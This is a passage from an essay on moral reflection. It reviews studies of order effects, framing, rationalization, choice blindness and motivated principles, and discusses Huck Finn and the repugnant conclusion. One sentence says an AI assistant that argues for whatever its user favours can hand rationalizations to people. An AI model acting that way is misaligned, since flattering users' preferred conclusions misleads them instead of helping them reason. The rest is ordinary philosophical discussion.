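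Of these, 10,440 (about 77%) led to a single ending. In the other 23%, the same person with the same starting point and weights could end up with different views, depending only on how she broke ties. Different people agreed much less often. Freivogel found 2,444 pairs in which each starting point led to exactly one ending, and the two endings were the same in 648 of them (27%).

Expecting two people with different starting points to reach identical views is demanding, so Freivogel also checked whether their views could be combined without contradiction. Only 7% of pairs were compatible at the start, compared with 31% of pairs of final views. Freivogel credits this gain to systematicity, since few theories are both simple and wide in scope. However, 17% of the pairs that were compatible at the start became incompatible. In those cases, the only theories that fitted both people's commitments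 were unattractive, so each person chose a neater theory that contradicted the other's.

Freivogel also tested the charge that reflective equilibrium can justify anything. He took 30 sets of logical relations and ran the model from all 2,186 possible starting points in each. Typically, about 870 starting points led to one of the best endings, and together they reached only 22 different ones, so the method rules out most positions. But every sentence was a commitment in at least one of those endings, and its negation was a commitment in at least one other.

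Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium is a pluralist account of justification, on which people can be justified in holding different views, but that this is far from "anything goes". His simulations support this conclusion, though he chose weights that made the best endings common. Other weights gave broadly similar results. His simulated people also never talk to each other. He points out that real people who discover that they have reached drastically different equilibria should take this as a reason to reconsider, which might bring them closer together or drive them further apart.

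### Order effects in people

The simulated reasoners weigh every sentence by the same formula no matter how recently they encountered it, but people often don't. In *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?* (2012), Schwitzgebel and Cushman gave hypothetical moral cases in varying order to professional philosophers and two comparison groups. Some were trolley cases. Some concerned moral luck, such as whether a drunk driver who kills someone is more to blame than one who gets home safely. Others compared doing harm with allowing it, such as snatching a life preserver from a drowning person and failing to offer him one's own. The order of the cases changed the philosophers' judgments about as much as it changed the other groups'.

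The order in which philosophers saw the cases also seemed to change their principles. The doctrine of double effect holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a side effect of pursuing it. It offers a reason to condemn pushing a man in front of a trolley but permit diverting the trolley towards him. Among philosophers who saw the diversion case first, 62% endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who saw the pushing case first. If this result is right, a trivial difference in presentation can change which moral principles someone accepts, which can then influence how she judges other cases.

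Three years later, Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2015), in *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, looked for conditions that would shrink the effect. They recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy, nearly all PhDs, and 921 people with graduate degrees in other subjects. Each participant read two cases about a runaway boxcar that is about to kill five people. In one (Switch), someone diverts it onto a sidetrack, where it kills one person. In the other, someone either pushes a hiker into its path (Push) or pulls a lever that drops a person into its path (Drop). Participants rated each action from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad).

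| Case | Mean rating when shown first | Mean rating when shown second | Effect size (*d*) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Switch | 3.2 | 4.2 | 0.62 |
| Drop | 4.8 | 4.3 | 0.31 |
| Push | 5.5 | 5.2 | 0.18 |

The effect size *d* is the difference between the two averages divided by the spread of the ratings. By the usual rule of thumb, 0.2 is small and 0.5 is medium. On average, people who saw Switch first rated it slightly good, and people who saw it second rated it slightly bad. People were also more likely to give Switch and Push the same rating when Push came first (45%) than when Switch came first (24%).

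Schwitzgebel and Cushman asked half of the participants to reflect by considering arguments on both sides, other versions of the case and other ways of describing it, and made them wait 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, with a median of 98 seconds on the first case instead of 49. The extra thought changed their answers, since fewer of them rated the two cases the same (39% instead of 54%). But the order effects were no smaller, in philosophers or anyone else, though the experiment was large enough to detect even a small reduction.

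Expertise did not reduce the order effect either. Philosophers who said they knew the trolley literature, or already had stable opinions about it, were just as susceptible. Among professors who specialise in ethics, 26% gave both cases the same rating when Switch came first, compared with 56% when it came second. For the other philosophers, the shares were 42% and 52%. The larger difference among specialists could be due to chance, but there is no sign that order affected them less.

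These participants may have been trying to be consistent, but that would not justify the effect of order on their ratings. Someone who has just condemned pushing the hiker may notice that diverting the boxcar also kills one person to save five, and judge it more harshly. Reflective equilibrium recommends this sort of adjustment. But the cases are equally similar in either order, so people who gave that similarity its proper weight would settle on the same pair of ratings whichever case they saw first.

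*Order effects in moral judgment* (2012) describes a more specific pattern, in which order changes people's judgment of an action only if they normally find it acceptable and have just considered an unacceptable one. The large shift in Switch fits this pattern well, but the smaller shifts in Push and Drop suggest that it doesn't explain every order effect.

The result about principles is the most worrying one for a reflection procedure, but also the least secure. In the second experiment, 59% of philosophers endorsed double effect when Switch came first and 62% when it came second, which is almost the same. Schwitzgebel and Cushman note that only 66 philosophers were in conditions close to those of the original study and had not heard of such research, too few for a proper comparison. They did find that 32% of philosophers who had read Drop said that harming someone face to face is better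 than harming him impersonally, compared with 22% of those who had read Push. Irrelevant differences between examples can therefore affect philosophers' principles, but nobody has shown that this happens reliably.

The experiments also provide little evidence about prolonged reflection, since a minute and a half with a questionnaire is very different from a year of thinking about killing and letting die. Schwitzgebel and Cushman admit that they would not expect Thomson's judgments about these cases to depend on which one she read first, but they add that they have not yet found evidence of a level of expertise at which the effect disappears.

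### Partial expertise

Moral judgments can also depend on how a case is described, even when the order of cases stays the same. In the best-known example, a disease threatens to kill a fixed number of people. Most people prefer a safe programme when the options are described by how many people will be saved, but a gamble when equivalent options are described by how many will die. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's 2015 experiment, 79% of philosophers chose the gamble in the "die" version and 32% in the "saved" version, compared with 83% and 43% of non-philosophers.

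In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five framing effects on moral philosophers and laypeople. In one case, Carl can make loud noises to draw a shark away from five swimmers, but the shark will then kill a fisherman. Some participants rated the claim that Carl should make noises "which will result in the five swimmers being saved", while others rated a version in which the stated result was the fisherman being killed. The wording had a significant effect on laypeople but not on moral philosophers. In a version of the disease case, framing affected both groups.

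Horvath and Wiegmann think their results show that philosophers have a genuine advantage in some cases, and that nobody could have predicted this without experiments. The evidence for this advantage is thin. Across all five cases, the framing effect was smaller in philosophers, but the difference was not statistically significant. In the discussion below their article, one of the two conceded that the shark result would not be significant after correcting for multiple tests, though he expected it to replicate. Horvath and Wiegmann also presented the five cases to everyone in the same order, so the study can't show whether philosophers resist order effects.

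So expertise may protect people against some irrelevant influences but not others. Marta would still be unwise to assume that her vegetarian teaching assistant, or a famous ethicist, was unaffected by the order in which he encountered the arguments. Handing the question to an AI assistant wouldn't avoid the problem, because language models show order effects too.

### The order of experiences

A defender of idealized values might say that all this applies only to people with limited time and attention. On this view, what Marta should value depends on what she would want if she were fully informed, and she would then have every argument available at once.

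David Sobel's *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being* (1994) and Connie Rosati's *Persons, Perspectives, and Full Information Accounts of the Good* (1995) raised a difficulty for this answer. Marta would need to know what various lives are like from the inside, and she can't learn that from a list of facts. She has to have the experiences, or something very close to them, in some order, and each one may change how the next one strikes her.

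Suppose her idealized self must know both what it is like to run a pig farm and what it is like never to have tasted meat. Neither order seems correct. If she runs the farm first, she will have eaten her own pork and can no longer learn what it is like never to have tasted meat. If she runs it second, she arrives as a lifelong vegetarian and may see only cruelty where a farmer's daughter would see a livelihood and a family tradition.

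Sobel considered a remedy in which the idealized person forgets each life before she begins the next and recovers all the memories at the end. This would keep the farm from affecting her experience of the vegetarian life. But she would eventually have to take in all the lives together, including their incompatible attitudes, and it is not obvious that one person could do this or what her reaction would show. Rosati also asked what sort of person would be reacting, since what someone takes from an experience depends on her character, and experiences change character. After a hundred lives, Marta may be so unlike the student who wondered about pork that it is unclear why the student should defer to her.

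The ice-cream taster in Sobel's later defence of idealization has an easier task, since she can rinse her mouth between flavours and vary the order. In Gloor's imaginary retreat, simulated copies of Marta could similarly have the same life experiences in different orders and compare their conclusions. They could not try every order, since even ten experiences have 3,628,800 possible orders, but a reasonable sample might be enough. If nearly all the copies agreed, the order of experiences would be a minor worry. If they disagreed, and no copy had reflected better than the others, Marta's values would be under-defined on that question.

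Sobel and Rosati's objection shows that "what Marta would want if fully informed" may have no single answer, and that anyone who relies on the phrase needs to say something about the order in which she experiences different lives. It doesn't show that her idealized values depend on order for every question. She would probably think it wrong to kick a dog for fun whatever the order.

### When path dependence is a defect

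The result of moral reflection can depend on the order in which a person encounters arguments and experiences. Whether this is a defect depends largely on why the order made a difference. Everyone has to encounter them in some order, so choosing one is a judgment call. But giving an argument extra weight merely because it came first is a pitfall, because a person can in principle notice this and correct for it.

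Sometimes one order of learning gives a better understanding. A student who learns some statistics before she reads studies of animal pain will follow them better than one who learns it afterwards and never rereads them. The first student's conclusion may depend on the order in which she learned things, but she has a good reason to trust that order.

Adopting a principle can also create new reasons. If Marta promises her sister that she will give up meat for a year, she has a reason to avoid meat that she did not have before she read Rachels. This kind of adoption bonus is a legitimate reason for action, but it is not evidence that principle A is true. If the bonus came only from selectively noticing support for A, it should not count at all. Marta can test for this by setting aside everything she came to believe only because she had already adopted A, and then comparing the two articles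 again.

Ties are harmless when little depends on them, as when two charities are equally good and Marta supports the one she heard about first, or when two differently worded principles agree about every case she will ever face. But in Beisbart and colleagues' example, the two endings contradict each other, and the sentences could be about whom it is permissible to kill. Freivogel's pluralism allows that a person may be justified in holding either view. Even so, someone who knows that a different tie-break would have led her to the opposite view shouldn't be very confident in her own, and she has little reason to call people who reached the other one unreasonable.

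How much Marta should do about this depends on whether she can change her mind later. If she is only deciding what to cook on Sunday, she can act on her current view and revise it next month. If she is about to sell the family pig farm, it is worth going through the arguments again in a different order, or asking a friend who started with the other article what he concluded.

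## Rationalization

In rationalization, a person's conclusion comes from something other than the reasons she gives for it. She favours an answer first, often out of self-interest, and the same motive then guides her search for reasons and lowers her standards for accepting them. She could go through the arguments in every possible order and still find that they support the answer she already wanted.

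*Rationalization in Moral and Philosophical Thought* (Schwitzgebel and Ellis, 2016) gives the example of Dana, who gets a $20 bill instead of $1 in her change at a newsstand. She notices the mistake and wants to keep the money. Walking away, she thinks that a man who can't count change shouldn't be selling newspapers, that he sold her wet ones twice last week, and that nearly everybody keeps extra change. If she had seen another customer do the same, she would have thought it plainly wrong.

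Dana isn't lying, because for the moment she believes her excuses. Schwitzgebel and Ellis suggest two questions for diagnosing cases like hers:

- If these reasons had not been available, would she have been about as confident anyway?
- If she had not wanted the conclusion, would she have found these reasons too weak?

For Dana, the answer to both questions is yes. She would have found another excuse without the wet newspapers, and she wouldn't have accepted any excuse if not for the $20. The questions don't define rationalization, though, because even a determined rationalizer sometimes gives up when she can't find a halfway plausible excuse, and sometimes she happens to find a reason that would convince anyone.

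Rationalization differs from an honest mistake in whether the person would change their behavior on learning that their stated reason was false. Suppose Marta says she eats pork because a report found that the farms are humane, but the report is false. If she would stop eating pork on learning this, the report really was her reason. If she would look for another report instead, it probably wasn't.

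There is also nothing wrong with looking for reasons after reaching a conclusion. Most people are sure that a surgeon must not kill an unwilling person to save five others with the organs, and they may reasonably look for the principle that explains why. Schwitzgebel and Ellis also think it fair to read an ice-cream trade group's study on the health benefits of ice cream expecting to find a flaw. In both cases the person has good grounds for favouring the conclusion, whereas Dana favours hers only because she would like to have $20.

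A rationalization can outlast the motive behind it. If Dana later sees Julio keep extra change at a café, she may infer that he did nothing wrong, since she did nothing wrong at the newsstand. She gains nothing from this conclusion, and the inference is valid. The fault is in a premise she accepted long ago, so she could check her reasoning about Julio very carefully without finding it.

### Why skill in argument may make it worse

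Schwitzgebel and Ellis (2018) compare rationalization to crime, which requires a motive and an opportunity. People have a motive to rationalize about moral questions because they care about the answers, and an opportunity because hardly any of the answers can be proved. Someone reflecting on a moral question has to decide which analogies are apt, which experts to trust and which objections are serious, and can favour their preferred side a little each time. Suppose ten considerations bear on whether to eat pork and, fairly weighed, leave the question even. Someone who treats each one as favouring pork by odds of just 1.2 to 1 will end up with odds of 1.2¹⁰, or about 6 to 1, in favour of eating it.

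People who are good at arguing are better at spotting weak arguments, but they are also better at finding arguments for whatever they already favour. Schwitzgebel and Ellis remark that an ethicist who wants to steal a library book could probably justify it with half a dozen theories. They cite a review by the psychologist Keith Stanovich and colleagues, who found that the tendency to favour one's own side is largely independent of intelligence. They also cite Dan Kahan, who found on several measures that people who rely more on explicit reasoning show more motivated thinking. An AI assistant that argues for whatever its user favours can provide rationalizations to people who are less good at arguing.

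The evidence about philosophers is less alarming. Schwitzgebel and Joshua Rust compared professors' moral opinions with their behaviour and found a low to moderate match for ethicists, other philosophers and professors in other fields alike. If ethicists were unusually good at inventing principles to excuse what they already did, their opinions should have matched their conduct better than other people's. Together with the order effects in philosophers' judgments, this result suggests that training in ethics gives little protection, but not that it does harm.

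Watching for one's own bias may not help much, because bias works mostly unconsciously and people tend to think they are less biased than others. Someone who checks her reasoning for bias and finds none may end up more confident in that reasoning than if she had never checked.

Rationalization might not matter if people could tell good arguments from bad ones regardless of their origin. Chemists rightly judged the proposed structure of benzene on its merits, though it came to its discoverer in a dream. A community may even benefit from stubborn advocates of unpopular views. But Schwitzgebel and Ellis argue that the quality of a moral argument is hard to judge, and that a community will not reject bad arguments if its members share the motive behind them. Someone reflecting alone is in a worse position because she has no rivals to catch her mistakes.

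### Defending the opposite of one's own answer

In *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012) used a magic trick to test how closely people's stated reasons are tied to their moral opinions. They stopped 160 people in a park and asked them to rate 12 moral statements from 1 (completely disagree) to 9 (completely agree). About half rated general principles, and the others rated issues then in the Swedish news, such as government surveillance of email.

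The statements were on a slip of paper lightly glued to the first page. When participants folded the page over the back of the clipboard, the slip stuck there and exposed a second set of statements, some of which reversed the originals. Someone who had agreed that the government ought to be forbidden to read people's email now saw the same rating beside the claim that it ought to be permitted. The experimenters asked participants to read out and explain three of their answers, two of them to reversed statements.

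Participants noticed a little under half of the reversals, even counting those who mentioned a suspicion only afterwards, and 69% of participants missed at least one. Three raters who did not know the original answers read the transcripts. By their unanimous judgment, 53% of participants argued for the opposite of their original opinion at least once. Participants noticed more of the reversals when their opinions were strong, but they still missed nearly a third when the original rating was a 1 or a 9.

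These people weren't rationalizing as Dana was, because they had nothing to gain from the reversed answer. They were explaining what looked like their own rating, and it was reasonable for them to trust their own handwriting. Hall and colleagues add that being willing to see the other side of a hard question may be a virtue. But someone who can fluently explain why she holds a view she rejected ten minutes ago can't treat fluency as evidence that her explanations give her real reasons.

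Choice blindness, the failure to notice such a swap, is a well-supported effect. In the original experiment, participants chose the more attractive of two faces, and *Self-Relevance Does Not Moderate Choice Blindness in Adolescents and Children* reports that they missed 87% of the swaps at the time. Researchers have replicated the effect across a variety of domains, according to *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm* (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014).

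### Principles picked to suit a verdict

In *The motivated use of moral principles* (2009), Uhlmann, Pizarro and colleagues looked for motivated rationalization. They gave 88 students a story in which someone throws a large man in front of a trolley to save 100 people. In one version, the man was named Tyrone Payton and the 100 people were members of the New York Philharmonic. In the other, he was named Chip Ellsworth III and they were members of the Harlem Jazz Orchestra. The students then rated the act and general principles, such as the claim that it is sometimes necessary to let an innocent person die to save more people.

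Liberals were more willing to endorse the killing, and the principles that would justify it, when the victim was named Chip. More conservative students showed no reliable difference. The same pattern appeared among 176 people who read about throwing an injured man off an overcrowded lifeboat, in versions that differed only in the man's name. In a study of 144 students during the Iraq War, conservatives were more accepting of civilian deaths when an American attack killed Iraqis than when an Iraqi attack killed Americans, while liberals showed no reliable difference.

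The lifeboat study is an invariance test, and its participants accepted the premise that a victim's race should not matter. Of those the researchers asked, 92% said that a different race would not have changed their answers. In a separate survey of 238 students, 87% said that a victim's race is irrelevant to such decisions, and the same share said so of nationality.

The researchers also gave 38 students both trolley stories. Liberals who read about Tyrone first tended to reject sacrificing him, and then rejected sacrificing Chip too. Those who read about Chip first were more favourable to both sacrifices. The students' ratings of the two stories were almost perfectly correlated (0.98), so they seem to have picked a principle to suit the first victim and then applied it fairly to the second. Their answers would pass a check for consistency, which is most of what reflective equilibrium offers.

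These results are much shakier than the evidence for choice blindness. In four of the five studies, the key result was only just statistically significant. The test on the 38 students had 68 degrees of freedom, which suggests that it counted each student's two nearly identical answers as separate evidence. That would make the result look stronger than it was. In the last study, Uhlmann and colleagues tried to create the motive by having students unscramble sentences with patriotic or multicultural words, a kind of priming that other researchers have often failed to reproduce. No direct replication of any of the five studies seems to exist.

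### When listing reasons changes the answer

A person who wants to avoid rationalizing might write out her reasons before reaching a conclusion. In *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993) found that this can cause problems too. They showed 43 women students five posters: a Monet, a Van Gogh and three humorous ones, two of them captioned photographs of cats. Half of the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, and the others wrote about their studies and career plans. Each student then privately chose a poster to take home.

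Ninety-five percent of the students who had not analysed their reasons took a Monet or Van Gogh poster, compared with 64% of those who had. Both groups liked their posters equally when they chose them, but when the researchers telephoned about 25 days later, the students who had analysed their reasons were less satisfied.

Wilson and colleagues suggest that people write down the reasons that are easiest to put into words, which may not be the ones that matter most to them. On this account, people then adopt the opinion those reasons support, and their old feelings return over the following weeks. In an earlier paper, *Thinking too much* (1991), Wilson and Schooler found that students who analysed their reasons agreed less with experts about strawberry jam. But disagreeing with an expert about jam isn't a mistake. The poster study is better evidence because it used the students' own later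 satisfaction as the standard.

This is nearly the reverse of rationalization. Dana started with a conclusion and found reasons to support it, whereas here the conclusion was based on whichever reasons came easily to mind. The same could happen to Marta if she listed what she values about Sunday lunch. She might write "it tastes good," which is easy to write and easy to dismiss, and leave out what the meal means to her grandmother because that is harder to express.

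The lesson applies only partly to morality, because a first reaction to a poster is a good guide to what one will enjoy, while a first moral reaction may be what needs correcting. In another study, Wilson and two colleagues found that people who knew a lot about politics did not change their political attitudes after analysing their reasons, so knowledge may protect people. The poster study was small, and it is unclear whether its result replicates.

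### Whether reflection corrects first reactions

According to the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's social intuitionist model, a quick intuition usually produces a moral judgment, and people then reason mainly to defend it to others. They change their minds mostly when someone else says something that prompts a new intuition, and seldom through private reflection.

Haidt's best-known evidence is a story about Julie and Mark, adult siblings who sleep together once, use two forms of birth control, tell nobody and feel closer afterwards. Most people call this wrong, citing birth defects and then damage to the relationship. When the interviewer points out that the story rules both out, many say they can't explain why it is wrong but just know that it is. Critics reply that people may reasonably doubt the story's assurance that no harm will result, in which case their reasons are real. Choice blindness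 also poses a problem for Haidt's view. As Hall and colleagues point out, if people had a strong gut feeling about each statement, the reversed statements should have felt wrong.

In *Reflection and reasoning in moral judgment* (2012), Paxton, Ungar and Greene set out to show that reflection matters. In their first experiment, participants who took the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of puzzles whose obvious answers are wrong, before judging moral dilemmas were more willing than others to accept harm for the greater good. In the second, participants read about two siblings who had consensual sex, along with a strong or a weak argument that the siblings had done nothing wrong. The strong argument was more persuasive only when participants had extra time to think.

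The first experiment has not replicated. FORRT's *Reflection and Reasoning in Moral Judgment*, an entry in an online atlas of replications, lists two attempts to replicate the 2012 paper, both of which failed. One was part of a large preregistered project on experimental philosophy, in which the researchers set their criterion for success in advance. In the original experiment, among participants who did the puzzles first, those who did better on them also gave more greater-good answers (a correlation of 0.39). A student report, *Replication of Experiment 1 by Paxton, Unger, and Greene*, gives a correlation of 0.14 for one of the failed attempts, which is consistent with chance.

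Herec and colleagues (2022) ran two preregistered replications of the sibling experiment with Czech students. Even a reliable result from this experiment would show only how people rate an imaginary case a few minutes after reading an argument.

It's also unclear which way reflection should move people. Accepting harm for the greater good is an improvement only if that is the right view of the dilemmas. *Reflective reasoning enhances norm sensitivity in moral dilemmas* (Kara-Yakoubian, 2025) describes a study in which thinking about reasons made people more sensitive to moral rules but not to consequences. The laboratory evidence therefore neither refutes Haidt nor shows that reflection is powerless.

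### Students who changed what they ate

A better test would use a real habit that people would like to keep. The students in the meat experiments by Schwitzgebel and colleagues could have rationalized, since most of them presumably enjoyed meat and were free to look for a flaw in Rachels's article. Yet more of them came to think factory-farmed meat unethical, and they bought less meat. *Moral Philosophy Courses Can Change Students’ Behavior*, a report on the philosophy news site Daily Nous, adds that the researchers saw no sign of a rebound in the two months they monitored.

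In the follow-up, half of the students also saw a film. Schwitzgebel and colleagues again found more negative attitudes to factory farming, more pledges to eat plant-based food and a change in dining-hall purchases. They also cite a separate experiment in which Jalil and colleagues (2020) found that students bought less meat after studying such material. Repeated experiments therefore support this finding better than Uhlmann's or Paxton's, though all the evidence concerns meat and university students.

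It is less clear that the argument caused the effect. The film may have prompted a new intuition, as Haidt would expect, and some students may have wanted to agree with a vegetarian teacher, which is a motive for rationalizing in the other direction. But the results count against the view that people always find a way to keep believing what suits them. Schwitzgebel and Ellis make a similar point about philosophers who accept Peter Singer's argument that well-off people should give most of their wealth to charity, since few of these philosophers can have wanted it to be true.

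Ethicists' diets suggest that beliefs are easier to correct than habits. Faunalytics' *Do Ethicists Eat Less Meat?* summarises a survey in which almost 60% of ethicists thought it wrong to eat the meat of mammals, compared with just under 45% of other philosophers and 19.6% of professors in other fields. The three groups differed much less in what they ate. An ethicist who eats steak while believing it wrong may be weak-willed, but she is not rationalizing, because she hasn't changed her belief to justify what she eats.

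### Conditions that favour correction

Correction is more likely when a person chooses her principle before she knows whom it will favour. The liberals who read about Tyrone and then Chip made the comparison only after they had settled on a principle. Marta could decide how much intelligence or capacity for pain matters by thinking about an animal she has no wish to eat, and then look up the facts about pigs.

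Schwitzgebel and Ellis also recommend writing in dialogue with a respected opponent who wants the opposite conclusion, because that person will notice excuses that the writer's friends would let pass. They admit that meeting rival views sometimes makes people more extreme. They also suggest that researchers state which conclusions they would prefer to avoid. Marta could do this by writing at the start that she would hate to give up Sunday lunch. They present both ideas as worth exploring but unproven.

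The poster study gives her a reason to also write down her first reaction before listing any arguments, and to return to the question a few weeks later. If her original view has come back by then, she should ask whether her list left something out or whether she has just slipped back into a habit.

A person reflecting on a moral view can't reliably observe her own motives, so it is safer for her to track her confidence. She could note how sure she is of the view and which reason matters most to her. If she later learns that this reason is false but is still exactly as sure, it was probably never what convinced her.

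## Following an argument too far

Someone with no stake in the answer can still reason her way out of a moral response that was right. The main example in *The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn* (Bennett, 1974) comes from Mark Twain's novel. Huck, a white boy from slave-owning Missouri, is helping Jim escape from Miss Watson, who owns him. As they drift towards the place where Jim will be free, Huck's conscience begins to torment him, because he thinks he is helping to rob Miss Watson, who never did him any harm. Then Jim says that if he can't buy his children out of slavery he will have them stolen, and Huck, horrified, sets off in a canoe to turn him in. Jim calls after him that Huck is the only friend he has. When two slave hunters ask whether the man on the raft is black or white, Huck tries to tell the truth and can't. He says "white", and goes back believing he has done wrong.

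Huck's principles are wrong, though nearly everyone he knows shares them, and his sympathy (Bennett's word for any kind of fellow-feeling) is right. If his will had been stronger, he would have turned Jim in.

Heinrich Himmler, who ran the Nazi concentration camps, resolved a similar conflict the other way. He praised his SS generals for carrying out mass murder while remaining "decent fellows". Bennett reads him as wanting his men to keep their sympathies but act against them. Himmler's physician thought the same inner conflict caused his nausea and stomach convulsions. Himmler had good reason to flatter himself, so his speeches are weak evidence of what he felt, but they show him treating pity as a weakness to overcome out of duty.

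Bennett wants people to let their feelings put pressure on their principles, without giving those feelings "a blank cheque". Sympathy can also lead people to act badly, as when a mother refuses to hand her sick, terrified child to a doctor.

### How small doubts add up

Suppose Marta follows a ten-step argument from the badness of a pig's pain to the conclusion that people ought to exterminate foxes, because foxes hurt rabbits. She is 90% sure of each step. If the steps are independent, the chance that all ten are true is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. She can easily miss this because she treats each step she accepts as certain when she uses it as a premise for the next.

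The steps of a real argument are seldom independent. Suppose an argument has ten steps, each 90% likely to be true. If the steps are either all true or all false, the chance that all ten are true is 90%. If no two can be false at once, the ten 10% chances of error add up to 100%, so the argument is certain to contain a mistake. In general, the probability that every step is true is the probability of the first step multiplied by the probability of each later step given that the earlier ones are true. If the first step is 90% likely and each of the other nine is 98% likely given the earlier ones, the result is about 75%.

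A mistake in the argument wouldn't make its conclusion false, since there might be other reasons to exterminate foxes. But if the steps together entail the conclusion, she can't consistently be more confident that all the steps are true than that the conclusion is. If she remains 95% sure that exterminating foxes would be wrong, she must think it at least 95% likely that some step is false, even if she can't say which. With ten steps, she can think this without strongly doubting any of them, provided her doubts hardly overlap. With only three, she must strongly doubt at least one, because three steps at 90% each are at least 70% likely to all be true, however they are related. A short argument for a startling conclusion is therefore harder to dismiss than a long one.

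Some people find nearly every argument convincing. The blogger Scott Alexander writes in *Epistemic Learned Helplessness* that "taking ideas seriously" is the wrong strategy for 99% of people, 99% of the time. Joe Carlsmith recounts the experience behind this view in the interview *Joe Carlsmith on navigating serious philosophical confusion* (Wiblin, Rodriguez and Harris, 2023). Alexander used to read conspiracy theories and then their rebuttals, found each convincing in turn, and eventually decided to trust the experts. For someone like that, finding an argument convincing is hardly evidence that it is sound, and other people can exploit this weakness.

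### Principles stretched beyond familiar cases

Bennett's third example is Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian who argued that God is right to torture sinners for ever. He reasoned that a punishment should be exactly as bad as the crime. God is infinitely excellent, so any crime against him is infinitely bad, and only an infinite punishment will match it.

The main problem with this short argument is its first premise, rather than doubt accumulated over many steps. The premise sounds reasonable because people are thinking of thieves and murderers, but those cases equally support a rival principle, that punishment should grow with the crime up to some limit on what anyone can deserve. The two principles differ only in cases nobody has experienced, and Edwards applied his to one of them without any independent reason to prefer it.

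Marta could make the same mistake with pigs. She could condemn factory farms on the principle that people should prevent suffering whenever they can, or on the principle that people should not cause suffering for trivial reasons, but only the first gives her a reason to exterminate foxes. Reflective equilibrium favours broad principles, so someone using it may adopt the first one before considering what it implies about foxes.

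Edwards taught that the saved will rejoice as they watch the damned suffer, and will feel no pity because pity would not be fitting. Pity might have stopped him from following his argument this far, but Bennett suspects that ordinary sympathy played only a small part in Edwards's life.

### Considerations that are hard to put into words

Bennett notices that all the stated reasons in Huck's conflict are on one side. Huck can explain what he owes Miss Watson, but when Jim thanks him, he "just felt sick". If he had listed the arguments for and against turning Jim in, he would have had nothing to write against it. The students who listed their reasons before choosing a poster had a milder version of this problem.

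*Mr Bennett on Huckleberry Finn* (1975), a reply in the same journal, draws the awkward conclusion that the triumph of sympathy over morality is also a triumph of irrationality over reason. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly offers a way to avoid this conclusion. She thinks Huck has been noticing throughout the journey, without putting it into words, that Jim is a person just like him. On this reading, Huck responds to the best reason available, though he couldn't have stated it.

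In *Huckleberry Finn's Conscience*, Clarke (2020) replies that Bennett and Arpaly overlook the end of the novel. Jim is locked in a cabin, and Huck's friend Tom Sawyer wants to stage an elaborate escape like those in adventure stories. For three weeks the boys leave Jim there with rats, snakes and spiders. They hide a piece of a brass candlestick in his food, he breaks his teeth on it, and Huck is pleased with how well it worked. Even on the raft, when Jim talks about stealing his own children, Huck sympathises with their owner, a man he has never met.

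Clarke concludes that Huck's sympathies are too shaped by his principles to be a reliable check on them. He thinks Huck needed more conscious deliberation, which Huck gave up as too much trouble after lying to the slave hunters. Huck already disapproved of selling members of enslaved families separately. He could have reasoned from there to helping Jim's children, so a better argument might have corrected his bad one. On the day, his nausea was still a better guide than any argument he had, but an unexplained feeling is a reason to look further, and it may turn out to be another product of the same upbringing.

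### The repugnant conclusion

In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), the philosopher Derek Parfit described a case that tests how far to follow an argument. The repugnant conclusion is that some much larger population, in which everyone has a life barely worth living, would be better than a population of ten billion people with excellent lives.

Anyone who ranks populations by total welfare has to accept this conclusion, because enough tiny amounts of welfare add up to more than any fixed total. But it also follows from assumptions that many other people share. Let 100 stand for an excellent life and 0 for a life that is neither good nor bad for the person living it.

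| World | People | Welfare of each |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 billion | 100 |
| A+ | 10 billion, and 10 billion more elsewhere | 100 for the first group, 50 for the second |
| B | 20 billion | 80 |
| Z, after 20 rounds | about 10,500 trillion | about 1.2 |

A+ seems no worse than A, since it adds people who are glad to be alive and harms nobody. B seems better than A+, because it has more total welfare, a higher average and no inequality. So B seems better than A. Each further round doubles the population and cuts welfare per person by a fifth, and after 20 rounds the result is Z.

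The argument uses the same two judgments in every round, plus the assumption that if one world is better than a second and the second is better than a third, the first is better than the third. Marta therefore can't dismiss it as 40 small doubts adding up. If she is 90% sure of both judgments and the assumption, each as a general rule, she has to be at least 70% sure that Z is better than A. Accepting that result has drawbacks, and so does every way of avoiding it.

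| Response | What it gives up |
|---|---|
| Accept that Z is better | The conviction that excellent lives for ten billion people are better than any number of barely tolerable ones |
| Rank worlds by average welfare | The belief that adding happy people can't make things worse merely because others are happier. It also implies that if everyone is in agony, adding people in slightly less agony is an improvement |
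| Count only welfare above some level, such as 20 | The belief that a life worth living never makes the world worse. It can also be better to add one person in agony than a thousand people with lives at 10 |
| Treat adding a person as neither good nor bad | The value of creating a wonderful life and, in the simplest version, any preference for creating a happier person over a less happy one |
| Hold that no quantity of lesser goods outweighs the best ones | The belief that a tiny loss in quality can always be made up for by enough extra people |
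| Deny that "better than" carries over from one comparison to the next | The ability to rank worlds from best to worst |

Gustaf Arrhenius has proved that no ranking of populations can satisfy a short list of conditions, each of which is hard to deny. Any such ranking, however ingenious, must therefore violate at least one of them.

Carlsmith warned Wiblin and colleagues against expecting too much from accepting Z to keep the simplicity of the total view. The total view also implies that, for any utopia and any amount of hellish suffering, a world with that suffering and enough barely happy lizards is better than the utopia. And if the universe is infinite, the view is no longer simple, because adding one more happy person to an infinite total leaves it unchanged. Someone who accepted Z for simplicity then needs the kind of complications she was trying to avoid.

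The feeling that Z is terrible is also poor evidence. Nobody can picture 10,500 trillion people, and anyone who tries to imagine a life barely worth living may end up imagining one that is not worth living. Both the principles and the intuition are being applied far outside familiar cases, so it would be a mistake to be very sure of any response.

### Whether reflection can destroy moral knowledge

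Marta could also lose a moral response without any argument against it. In *Ethics and the Limits of Philosophy* (1985), Williams claims that "in ethics, reflection can destroy knowledge". He starts from what he calls thick concepts, which both describe and evaluate. Moore gives the example of infidelity in *Williams on Ethics, Knowledge, and Reflection* (2003). To accuse someone of infidelity is partly to condemn them, but the accuser must withdraw the charge if the accused had no agreement to break.

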